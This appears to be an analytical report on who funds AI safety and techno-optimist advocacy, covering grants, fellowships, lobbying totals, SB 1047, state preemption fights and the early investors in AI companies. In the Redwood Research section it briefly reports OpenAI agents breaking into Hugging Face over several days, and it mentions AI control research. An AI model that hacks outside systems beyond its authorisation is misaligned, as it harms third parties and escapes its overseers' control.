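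Public grant lists do not clearly show what AI-risk grants pay for. Under the single heading "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", Open Philanthropy listed $5.4 million for an AI governance initiative at Oxford, $3 million for the Centre for the Governance of AI, $2.3 million for advocacy by a group called Global Shield, and $20,000 in prizes for a programming competition.

The largest awards of 2026 shift funding further toward research. Three of them, to Resolution, Redwood Research and Epoch AI, total about $298 million, close to 30% of what Coefficient expected to commit that year. Spending on persuasion is growing too. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) describes one such commitment by a Silicon Valley nonprofit close to the AI safety movement.

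### Four grants and what came of them

In 2019 Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. *A genealogy of AI safety* ranks it as the largest governance grant made between 2014 and 2019. Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence agencies' research arm, became CSET's first director and left for the White House two years later.

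CSET writes mainly about computer chips, technical talent, military uses of AI and China. Its researchers argued for restricting China's access to chipmaking equipment before the United States imposed sweeping controls in October 2022. Some AI-risk grantmakers count those controls among the few concrete steps anyone has taken against the worst outcomes. It is hard to tell how much credit CSET deserves, because security officials had their own reasons for wanting the controls. The grant clearly bought influence over policy, but CSET gained it mostly by being useful on national security and seldom addressed extinction.

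Redwood Research is best known for its work on AI control, the search for safeguards that hold even if a model tries to get around them. Open Philanthropy gave it $25.4 million between 2021 and 2023, and the FTX Future Fund added $6.6 million a few months before FTX collapsed. The 2026 award of more than $35 million a year is roughly four times Open Philanthropy's earlier yearly rate. Stan puts the grant at $36 million, which may be the amount for a single year.

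The earlier grants to Redwood produced an unusually public result. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in an attack that lasted several days. Redwood was one of two main outside groups that OpenAI brought in (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*), and its chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped conduct the independent investigation. OpenAI was seeking expertise that philanthropists had paid to develop. The investigation also gave the public evidence that agents can behave dangerously, so research grants can help persuade people even when nobody runs a campaign.

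Epoch AI collects data on the computing power, cost and abilities of AI systems. Its $68 million award is more than double what Coefficient gave it over the previous four years. Epoch plans to roughly triple its capacity, adding benchmarks, data and programmes on the economics of AI. Both camps use such figures, since a chart of rapid progress can alarm a legislator or excite an investor. Epoch is also hard to classify, and *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists 5 of its staff under technical work and 20 under non-technical.

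Coefficient's $160 million grant to Resolution is slightly more than it spent on all technical safety research in 2025. Geoffrey Irving leads Resolution, which aims to use AI systems to speed up mathematical and experimental work on alignment. According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, only $108 million is certain. The other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the work needs. Coefficient agreed to the grant within six weeks of the first conversation and is initially Resolution's only funder.

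The money pays for researchers and computing, though Resolution rules out doing large training runs itself. Salaries are well above what universities and nonprofits normally pay. A small part of the money will go to other alignment researchers and to services they share.

It is too early to judge the result, and Resolution itself would count good evidence that alignment is hard as a success. According to *Regranting in 2026*, four people with small budgets to allocate on Manifund gave $143,000 in August 2023 to start Timaeus, a research group that later merged with Resolution. Manifund uses this to argue for small speculative grants, but it was raising money for more of them when it made the argument. The merger and the large grant that followed show that a bigger funder was impressed, but they do not show that anyone has made AI safer.

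### The Horizon fellowships

The sharpest dispute over AI-risk money concerns a fairly small technology policy fellowship, which passed from Open Philanthropy to a new nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, in 2022. Horizon recruits people who know about AI or biosecurity, trains them in how Washington works, and pays them while they spend a year or more in a congressional office, a federal agency or a think tank. Congressional offices have tight budgets and few technical staff, so they have good reason to want an expert whose salary someone else covers.

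In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington through Horizon. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators working most closely with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing a licensing system for advanced AI, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI. Other fellows were at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. Politico put the initial funding at nearly $3 million.

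Politico described the fellows as part of a network pushing Washington to focus on long-term catastrophe. Critics of the network said this focus would crowd out rules on harms that AI already causes. They also said it would help leading AI companies, because large companies can meet licensing requirements more easily than small competitors can. Open Philanthropy had ties to those companies. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, its cofounder Holden Karnofsky then joined OpenAI's board, and Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

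Horizon and Open Philanthropy denied steering legislation. They said that Horizon ran the programme independently of its funder and took no side on bills, and that the offices hosting fellows decided what the fellows worked on. Horizon named its fellows publicly on its website, which Politico used as a source.

This answers the charge that a donor was giving fellows instructions, and Politico did not show a fellow inserting a donor's clause into a bill. It is a weaker answer to the concern that a fellowship may attract people who already think AI could be catastrophic and who need no instructions once they reach the Senate. It is much harder to establish whether fellows changed what senators did, because senators interested in AI risk would be more likely to ask for such a fellow. Finding fellows in the offices that wrote AI bills therefore does not show that they caused the bills.

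The practice is also common. Two months later Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. That weakens the claim that AI-risk donors did something unusual. The ethical objection still applies, because in both cases an outside interest is paying someone who helps to write the law. Naming each fellow's funder in the office's own staff list would address part of that objection.

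Coefficient has since dealt with one of the conflicts more directly, though personal ties and earlier grants are harder to undo. It has begun investing in some for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, and in October 2026 it announced that by default it and Good Ventures would keep none of the shares. The shares go to the Against Malaria Foundation so that nobody deciding on AI policy grants stands to gain from the companies affected.

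### What the largest funder will not support

By late 2024, Good Ventures had told Open Philanthropy that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy on AI policy. Open Philanthropy's governance staff said the boundary was fuzzy and might move. They denied that Good Ventures avoided everything conservative, pointing out that it funded Horizon and many other grantees who work with Republicans.

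Neither organisation has published an exact list of what falls outside the limits. Moskovitz gave a general reason in 2024, when Good Ventures was withdrawing from several areas. He wrote that controversial grants use up energy, attention and political influence, which he has less of to spare than money. He has backed Democrats for years, and might also not want to strengthen groups whose other aims he opposes.

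People in the field disagreed about how much this mattered. Open Philanthropy's staff attributed it to a shortage of projects. They said they had looked for right-of-centre projects for years, had found few good ones, and could direct millions of dollars from other donors to any that appeared. Their critics replied that founders choose what to build partly based on what the main funder supports, so conservatives who expect a refusal never start an organisation, and the funder finds few projects. Both explanations are consistent with the small number of applications, so that number doesn't show which is right.

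Other donors have filled part of the gap. Longview Philanthropy funded US policy advocacy in 2025 because it considered the area underfunded. Tallinn's SFF now uses separate groups of evaluators with different values. One of these, the Freedom Track, expected to recommend $2 million to $4 million in 2026 but recommended $31.2 million, about half of SFF's main round. The full amount should not be counted as conservative money, especially since Moskovitz helped pay for the round.

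SFF's administrators will not work with people who spread messages advocating violence, and will not recommend work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI. In 2026 they asked nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 proposals whose likely harms and benefits were in dispute. They have named four of the nine, including the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank. The administrators admitted that the process involved confusion, delays and a backlash from evaluators, and said some applications that evaluators had recommended did not go forward.

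Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) announces that its US AI policy work will be led by Watney, a cofounder of the Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants to speed up scientific and industrial progress. He previously worked at the Mercatus Center and the R Street Institute, both known for favouring free markets. He describes the aim as well-tested ideas and "thoughtful people in the room to debate the tradeoffs", and he also oversees a fund for economic growth. The appointment suggests that Coefficient pays for more than warnings about AI, and it may make Coefficient more credible to conservatives, but it does not change what Good Ventures is willing to fund.

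### Campaigns for a pause or a ban

Groups that want to stop the development of the most advanced AI are small compared with the laboratories studying how to control it. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists 20 full-time staff at PauseAI, which organises protests and volunteers; 10 at ControlAI, which lobbies politicians for a ban on superintelligence; 10 at the Future of Life Institute; and 5 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation. Together the four groups have 45 people, compared with 620 in technical research.

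If each person costs $250,000 a year with overheads, the four groups spend about $11 million a year. Coefficient alone gave 14 times as much to technical research in 2025. The estimate is probably low, since *A genealogy of AI safety* lists a budget of about $7.5 million a year for MIRI by itself. But three times the estimate would still be about a fifth of Coefficient's research money. The Future of Life Institute could narrow the gap by drawing on Buterin's 2021 gift.

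The difference is partly practical. A laboratory can spend tens of millions of dollars on salaries and computing, while a protest group that relies on volunteers would struggle to spend as much well. US tax law also penalises a private foundation that earmarks a grant for lobbying, so research is simpler to fund. Election money, such as Public First Action's funding, goes through other channels.

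A senior member of the governance staff at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, writing in a personal capacity, thought that people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone should say so loudly and often, because political will was the main thing missing. But the same person thought that most concrete progress had come from dozens of specialists working for years out of public view.

Supporters of a pause think this gets the odds wrong. Using a rough model, one donor estimated in 2024 that a dollar given to policy work did about three times as much good as a dollar for technical research, mainly because research seemed unlikely to solve alignment in time. The model favored research instead if researchers had close to an even chance of succeeding without government help. The donor admitted that the inputs were guesses. The disagreement over funding laboratories like Resolution is about how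 likely research is to succeed, and someone who expects it to fail will think that the field has spent most of its money on the wrong work.

The new joint grant round, Lightcone Commons, may shift the balance a little because its evaluators include Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, who both want a halt. As of 1 November 2026, it had not published a list of recipients.

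## Investors, think tanks and lobbyists on the techno-optimist side

Money for techno-optimist advocacy comes mostly from venture capital firms, technology companies and trade groups, whose records rarely separate spending on AI from spending on other policy issues. The techno-optimist side has no equivalent of Coefficient Giving, and no foundation spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year arguing for faster AI.

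### The case for investing instead of giving

Andreessen's manifesto calls innovation in a market economy "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio". The ratio comes from the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that innovators in the United States kept about 2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, while the rest went to other people, mainly through lower prices. On those figures, each dollar of profit comes with about $49 of benefit to others, so a rich technologist who wants to do good should start or finance companies.

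This estimate gives the manifesto's argument only limited support. Nordhaus calculated an economy-wide average from productivity and profit data, which leave out most accidents and pollution. The average also doesn't show what one more investment achieves, since an investor who buys shares that someone else would have bought adds very little. Many AI-risk donors made their fortunes in software and might accept the 98% figure for most technologies, but they doubt that it applies to one that could kill its users.

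Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), in *The Little Tech Agenda*, called bad government policy the number one threat to startups. If they are right, investors who believe in techno-optimism have a reason to fund lobbying, because it protects the public benefits of new companies as well as the firm's returns. Johnston (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, surveys 18 of the firm's investments, including AI companion apps and a site hosting deepfake models, and argues that its partners want to set the rules while the companies they fund behave recklessly. The firm's lobbying spending doesn't show whether it acts from conviction or self-interest, since either motive would lead it to hire the same lobbyists.

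In 2024 the political scientist Daniel Drezner offered a different explanation for why a few rich people on both sides had so much influence over the debate about existential risk. He argued that few interest groups form around dangers that seem decades away, so anyone willing to spend money faces little competition. He urged ordinary foundations to fund better thinking about these risks. The shortage of interest groups has since ended, at least in Washington, where one lobbying executive told Bloomberg Government that every client now has AI "embedded".

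### Andreessen Horowitz

Andreessen Horowitz, also called a16z, more than tripled its federal lobbying in two years.

| Period | Federal lobbying by a16z |
|---|---|
| 2023 | $950,000 |
| 2024 | $1.8m |
| 2025 | about $3.49m |
| January to March 2026 | $660,000 |

The first two figures come from The American Bazaar, which took them from TechCrunch. The 2025 figure is calculated by subtracting them from the three-year total of $6.24 million reported by the Revolving Door Project, a critic of corporate influence on government. The firm's highest quarterly spending was $1.3 million, in the third quarter of 2025. That quarter it lobbied on digital assets, AI, tax, financial technology, open-source AI and the annual defence bill, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). The filing does not show how much of the total was for AI.

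The amounts a16z spends on lobbying are small by the standards of large companies but unusually large for an investor. Over the same part of 2025, a16z spent $1.49 million, General Catalyst $500,000 and Sequoia Capital $120,000, while the trade association for the entire venture capital industry spent $1.40 million.

The firm also paid outside lobbyists $1 million in 2025, more than three times as much as in 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. The $3.49 million probably already includes this, because a client's own total is meant to include what it pays its lobbying firms, as LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data* explains.

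Access to officials may matter more to Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) than the amount it spends. Collin McCune leads the firm's lobbying in Washington. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) reported that senior White House officials and Republican congressional aides regularly call a16z before anyone else outside government when they consider AI policy. One former White House official, speaking anonymously, told Bloomberg that in their judgment McCune could veto AI proposals, though he has no formal power to do so. In January 2025 the firm added Josh Arnold, a former Senate aide who had worked at Targeted Victory, the consultancy whose chief executive now helps to run Leading the Future.

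Several former a16z staff went into government. Sriram Krishnan, who became a general partner in 2021, was the White House's senior policy adviser on AI until June 2026. Scott Kupor, a managing partner for 16 years, runs the federal personnel office. Andreessen sits on the president's council of science advisers.

Connections like these do not prove that a16z was behind every decision that favored it. For example, the Revolving Door Project notes that a16z lobbied the health department, which in December 2025 proposed dropping a requirement that makers of health software disclose how they develop and test their AI. The lobbying may have influenced the proposal, but many health software companies wanted the same change, and the administration was cutting rules in most areas anyway.

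Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) spends many times more on elections than on lobbying. By May 2026, the firm and its two founders had given $115.5 million to federal political groups for the 2026 elections, according to a New York Times count reported in Engadget's *Andreessen Horowitz is the midterm elections' biggest donor*. Less than half of that money was clearly for AI. The firm and its founders gave more than George Soros ($102.9 million) and Elon Musk ($85 million), according to the Latin Times' account of the same count.

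| Recipient | Amount | Share | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $50m | 43% | AI |
| Fairshake and affiliates | $47.5m | 41% | Cryptocurrency |
| MAGA Inc. | $12m | 10% | Donald Trump |
| Parties, candidates and others | about $6m | 5% | Mixed |

The $12 million for MAGA Inc., the president's super PAC, could go in either of the first two rows because the administration has been friendly to both industries. Follow the Crypto, which tracks the crypto industry's donations, lists only $6 million for MAGA Inc. up to March 2026.

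The Revolving Door Project lists contributions to Leading the Future of $50 million from a16z and $25 million from Andreessen personally. The $50 million already includes Andreessen's share, since Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* attributes all of it to individuals at the firm. Duong, a researcher at the campaign group Americans for Financial Reform, counts $74 million for the main AI and cryptocurrency committees together, compared with $97.5 million in the table. The two counts probably cover different dates.

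In the 2024 elections, a16z gave $47 million to the cryptocurrency group Fairshake and its affiliates, and it has given them almost exactly the same amount in the current election cycle. AI therefore accounts for most of the increase in the firm's political giving. Leading the Future copied Fairshake in sending money through separate committees for each party and spending heavily in primaries.

### What the large companies lobby about

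The largest technology companies spent $109 million on federal lobbying in 2025, passing $100 million for the first time, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fuels Tech’s $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026). Meta spent $26.29 million, more than any other company in any industry, followed by Amazon ($17.89 million), Alphabet ($13.10 million) and Microsoft ($9.36 million), according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* puts Alphabet's total at $16.62 million because it counts all of the company's subsidiaries. The $109 million was about 2% of the $5.33 billion spent on all federal lobbying in 2025.

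Much of this money had little to do with AI. Meta spent $8 million in the first quarter of 2025, more than in any later quarter that year, while it was fighting a federal antitrust case that could have forced it to sell Instagram and WhatsApp. It also lobbied heavily on the Kids Online Safety Act and, according to Issue One, tried to add a clause giving companies immunity from lawsuits over children's safety and privacy. The big companies also lobby on digital taxes, trade, copyright and European technology rules. In the filings, a company that mentions one AI bill on a long list looks the same as one that spent the whole quarter on it.

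Bloomberg Government tried to measure AI lobbying by adding up what lobbying firms earned from clients whose filings mentioned AI. The total for 2025 was almost $130 million. It counts the entire fee even when AI is one of ten issues in a filing, and the search terms include "big data", "robotics" and "internet of things". It leaves out in-house lobbyists. It also doesn't measure techno-optimist lobbying, because it includes opponents of the AI companies. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants stronger copyright protection against AI training, paid lobbying firms more than $1 million, and a songwriters' association paid them more than Apple or Anthropic did.

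Companies that deal mainly in AI spend less on lobbying. In 2025, OpenAI spent $2.99 million and Nvidia spent $4.95 million, nearly eight times its 2024 figure. Adding a16z's $3.49 million brings the total to about $11.4 million, roughly a tenth of the Bloomberg total for the technology industry. But Nvidia lobbied largely for permission to sell chips to China, and a16z's figure includes lobbying on cryptocurrency.

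AI companies also disagree about regulation. Anthropic spent about $3.1 million on lobbying in 2025 and a record $1.97 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to Issue One's *Big Tech Spends Millions to Buy Influence in Washington*. Anthropic has supported some binding safety rules, so counting its lobbying as techno-optimist would misclassify some of that spending.

Lobbying spending by companies that specialize in AI is growing quickly. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* puts the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 23% more than in the second. That implies about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but Issue One's figures for the same three companies total only $4.4 million. The higher figure may double-count fees to outside firms, which the companies' own totals already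 include. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, about the same as a year earlier.

### Think tanks and trade groups

Donors to techno-optimist nonprofits are harder to identify from tax filings than the sources of AI-risk grants. Companies and venture capital firms, unlike private foundations, don't have to list the grants they make, so corporate money is the hardest kind to trace.

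Facebook, now Meta, helped to start the American Edge Project and supplied all of the $4 million reported on its first tax return. The group presented itself as a coalition of small businesses and other organisations. It first campaigned against antitrust bills that threatened the large platforms. It later made a similar argument about AI, saying that restrictions on American companies would help China.

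Chamber of Progress, founded by a former Google lobbyist, lobbies Congress and opposes state AI bills. It publishes a list of its corporate partners, which have included Google, Amazon and a16z, but doesn't disclose how much each one pays. It describes itself as centre-left and says its partners have no vote on its positions.

The Utah-based Abundance Institute argues that governments should let people experiment with AI and deal with harms as they appear. It grew out of a research centre at Utah State University that the Charles Koch Foundation helped to fund, though this does not show who funds the institute now. Koch's network has long supported free-market think tanks and is perhaps the nearest thing the techno-optimist side has to a large foundation, although AI is a minor part of its work.

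The Foundation for American Innovation, formerly the Lincoln Network, wants faster technological progress, though some of its staff also take catastrophic risks from AI seriously. In 2026 it was asked to advise Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund. The request shows that experts in the two camps talk to each other, though advising the fund is different from taking its grants.

The two sides' funding overlaps most clearly in the progress-studies movement, whose members study why science and industry advance and how to speed them up. Open Philanthropy gave grants to the Institute for Progress, Caleb Watney's former think tank. In 2025 it also set up a $120 million fund for economic growth and scientific progress, with money from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, and from Patrick Collison, a cofounder of the payments company Stripe. This makes Moskovitz and Tuna major donors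 to both AI safety and faster technological progress in general. But the Institute for Progress doesn't campaign to leave AI unregulated, so these grants are weak evidence that AI-risk donors are paying for their opponents.

Newer groups exist mainly to fight particular laws. The American Innovators Network, which started in 2025 with a16z's backing, paid a lobbying firm $10,000 in early 2026 to work for federal preemption of state AI laws. Trade groups can also pay for access that isn't counted in lobbying totals. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) describes how a dozen congressional aides flew to Austin at the industry's expense to meet executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell and other companies. Some of the aides worked for the leaders of the House Democrats' AI task force. Critics of the Horizon fellowships similarly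 object that AI-risk donors are paying for access, though fellows work in an office for a year rather than visiting for a few days.

### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most expensive AI models. The final version covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire independent auditors. The state could have sued a developer whose negligence led to a catastrophe, such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack.

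The bill's sponsors included the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm and the youth group Encode Justice. They argued that the bill mostly turned the leading companies' voluntary promises into legal duties, and that its cost threshold exempted almost every startup. Musk supported it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. After amendments, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

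Andreessen Horowitz, Meta, Google and OpenAI opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that safety rules for advanced models should come from the federal government. The venture capitalists worried most about open models, which anyone can download and change. A developer cannot switch off a copy running on somebody else's computer, and might stop releasing models openly if it could be liable for what strangers did with them. Startups that relied on free models would then suffer even though the bill didn't cover them. This was the opponents' strongest argument, and the amendments only partly addressed it. The popular warning that founders could go to prison for mistakes was misleading, because the criminal penalty in an early draft was for lying to the regulator, which it treated as perjury, and legislators later removed that penalty.

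Andreessen Horowitz paid Axiom Advisors, a Sacramento firm that lobbied against the bill on its behalf, $129,750 over 2023 and 2024. Some of this may have gone to other work, since California clients report what they pay a firm without dividing it by bill. Even the full amount is small for a bill this important. Opponents also had other ways to influence the result. Nancy Pelosi and several other Democratic members of Congress came out against the bill, and AI executives and investors could talk to the governor themselves.

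The legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom wrote that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones could be as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a risky setting. Opponents had also argued that the state should regulate uses instead of models, but Newsom's reasoning could equally support a broader law. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied against that bill as well. The opponents won a later and weaker law, but they did not keep California from regulating advanced AI.

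### The campaign to block state AI laws

After California, the industry put more effort into stopping states from regulating AI at all. The main argument for federal preemption is that 50 different sets of rules would burden small companies most, because they can't afford 50 compliance teams. Andreessen called the patchwork "a startup killer". Supporters also argue that AI products cross state borders and that delay would help China.

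Opponents of preemption reply that Congress has passed no comparable law, so preemption would often remove state rules without replacing them. These opponents include child-safety groups, unions, many state attorneys general and politicians of both parties, as well as AI-risk groups. Preemption would be easier to defend if it came with a strong federal standard, and the dispute has gradually shifted toward what that standard should contain.

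In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Issue One's *As Washington debates major tech and AI policy changes* reports that eight large technology companies spent $36 million on lobbying, across all issues, in the first half of that year. Over the same six months a16z spent $1.44 million. Anthropic also lobbied on the bill's AI provisions, and Amodei publicly opposed the ban. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. NOTUS reported that a second attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed in the autumn, again because of opposition in both parties.

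Congress did not pass the ban, but money and access may have helped its supporters at the White House. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered too burdensome. Bloomberg reported that a16z had helped influence the order's contents. Issue One calls the order a moratorium on AI regulation, which overstates its effect. The Justice Department can sue a state and agencies can try to withhold grants, but a president cannot repeal a state law.

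States therefore continued to legislate on AI while companies lobbied them. That same month, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, a safety law for advanced AI, after lobbying by a16z, OpenAI and others had narrowed it considerably. As part of that effort, a16z paid one Albany firm $50,000. It has also paid Axiom $360,000 since 2025 to work on AI bills in California. In Illinois, Leading the Future's affiliate Build American AI supported a bill similar to New York's, while the American Innovators Network criticised it. A journalist at Puck suspected that a16z, which backs both groups, was hedging.

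OpenAI's position also appears divided. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, contrasts the state-by-state approach of its chief strategist, called "reverse federalism", with donations by its president, Greg Brockman, to a super PAC seeking federal preemption of state laws. A company could want both if it expected similar state laws to lead to a national one. But Brockman made the donations personally, so they don't establish what the company wants.

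The accelerationists' most striking win in 2026 involved hardly any recorded spending. In May the White House was about to issue an executive order creating some oversight of powerful new models. According to Semafor, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks persuaded it to stop, even though OpenAI supported the order. Sacks, until recently Trump's adviser on AI, phoned the president that morning. Lawfare's account says he reportedly argued that voluntary reviews could harden into a licensing system and lose the United States its lead over China. One source in that account described the order as "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he had postponed it because he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. The call cost nothing and would not appear in any disclosure, but the three men's wealth and past support for Trump probably helped them to be heard.

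Supporters of preemption in Congress then offered concessions. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft that would block state laws on AI development for three years. It would also require audits twice a year of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). This was a much better offer to AI-risk advocates than the ten-year ban of 2025, which required nothing from the companies, but it satisfied few of the advocates. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group that thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, and House Democrats rejected it within hours. People at a16z had given Obernolte's campaign $8,667 by March, too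 little to explain views he had held for years.

The techno-optimists have been better at stopping federal rules than at removing state ones. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) records that Republican senators blocked attempts that month to speed two AI safety bills through the Senate. Blocking a bill is easier than passing one, because a single senator can object to a fast-track request, while a federal law overriding state rules needs majorities in both chambers and usually 60 votes in the Senate.

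The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, has contested every federal move toward preemption since the December order. It contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An agency can sometimes override state law, but only with authority from Congress. As of the end of November 2026, Congress had not passed a general AI preemption law.

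## Investment in AI companies and the donations it produces

People who feared advanced AI supplied much of the early money for OpenAI and Anthropic, now two of the leading AI companies. Ordinary investors supplied nearly all the money that came later. Shares in both companies are now worth enough to fund far more philanthropy than AI-risk donors have ever provided, but shareholders have set aside very little for AI risk.

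### OpenAI's first donors

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its founders announced that backers including Musk, Altman, Thiel, LinkedIn cofounder Reid Hoffman and Amazon's cloud business had committed $1 billion. Tax filings show that the nonprofit received $133.2 million in donations through 2021, about 13% of the amount committed, according to *Elon Musk used to say he put 100m in* (2023), which reproduces TechCrunch reporting. YC Research, one of the named backers, gave nothing.

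OpenAI's founders had said at the start that they expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the $1 billion in the first few years, so the gap doesn't prove that donors broke their promises. But *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* (2026) reports that OpenAI raised just under $50 million in 2018, against a goal of $100 million, and that Altman later described running it "on a shoestring".

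Musk used to say he had given OpenAI $100 million, but in court in 2026 he put the figure at $38 million (*I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars*, 2026). He had stopped his quarterly donations in 2017, the year OpenAI's leaders concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing. OpenAI (2024) says Musk agreed that it should become a for-profit company but demanded a majority of the shares and the post of chief executive. He left in February 2018 and later sued, arguing that Altman and others had enriched themselves by abandoning the nonprofit mission. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

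In March 2017, Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, spread equally over three years. If the tax filings include all of Musk's money, he and Open Philanthropy supplied about half of what the nonprofit received through 2021. Both gave at least partly because they were worried about AI.

When it made the grant, Open Philanthropy wrote that it expected the partnership to do more good than the money. Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he could press for caution. He left in 2021, and Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee who worked at the Georgetown research centre CSET, joined the board. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered them jobs, and Altman returned within five days. Toner then left the board. The grant had helped people worried about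 AI gain a say in how OpenAI was run, but they lost it when the staff and Microsoft opposed them.

It is harder to judge whether the donations sped up AI. They kept OpenAI going before it had a product to sell. But Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, more than seven times what donors gave through 2021, and OpenAI's founders might have gone to investors sooner if the donors had refused.

### Anthropic's early shareholders

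Dario Amodei and six colleagues who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. Jaan Tallinn led its first funding round, which raised $124 million, and Moskovitz also invested. In 2022 Anthropic raised another $580 million, about $500 million of it from Bankman-Fried's companies. That investment was separate from the FTX Future Fund's grants.

These two rounds made up about 0.5% of the $141 billion that Anthropic had raised before its stock-market listing, a total from Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The early money mattered because investors in a new laboratory take a risk that later investors don't, and help it hire the people who attract those later investors.

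Investors worried about AI risk had a motive that ordinary venture capitalists wouldn't. They invested in the hope that a cautious company at the frontier would set an example for the others and do safety research on the best models. The main objection is that another leading laboratory speeds up the race. Tallinn has acknowledged this, describing Anthropic as both a welcome safety effort and a further spread of the technology.

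The investment in Anthropic by Bankman-Fried's companies produced no money for AI safety. The managers of the FTX bankruptcy sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion and used the money to repay creditors. Anthropic has since issued many new shares, which shrinks earlier holders' percentages, but the stake would probably still have been worth tens of billions of dollars at the listing price.

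### Techno-optimist investors

In April 2023, Andreessen Horowitz, Thiel's Founders Fund and other venture firms bought just over $300 million of OpenAI shares. Andreessen published his manifesto six months later. His firm has also invested in Musk's xAI, and in December 2023 it led a €385 million funding round for Mistral, a French company that releases open models.

Investors don't divide into camps as neatly as advocates do, because a fund manager can think Anthropic's warnings are wrong and still expect its shares to rise. Thiel's Founders Fund co-led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February 2026, even though AFP describes the leading accelerationists as aligned with Thiel. Hoffman's venture firm, Greylock, has also invested in Anthropic.

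All of this money goes to building AI, but it gives the investors a financial interest in AI policy. Rules that delay new models would lower the value of both Andreessen Horowitz's and Tallinn's holdings, which makes Tallinn's support for limits on the speed of AI development more credible.

### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI restructured in October 2025 and renamed its nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation appoints the company's board and holds 26% of its shares, then worth about $130 billion (Olson, 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*). That is nearly 1,000 times the donations the nonprofit received through 2021, though commercial investors paid for most of the growth. The stake may now be worth much more. Musk valued the company at $800 billion in his testimony (quoted in Legum, 2026, *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*), which would make a 26%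 stake worth $208 billion.

The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. That is less than 1% of its $130 billion stake. US law requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets a year, which would be $6.5 billion on a stake of that size. The rule does not apply to the OpenAI Foundation because it is legally a public charity, but Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, suspects that it will eventually become a private foundation.

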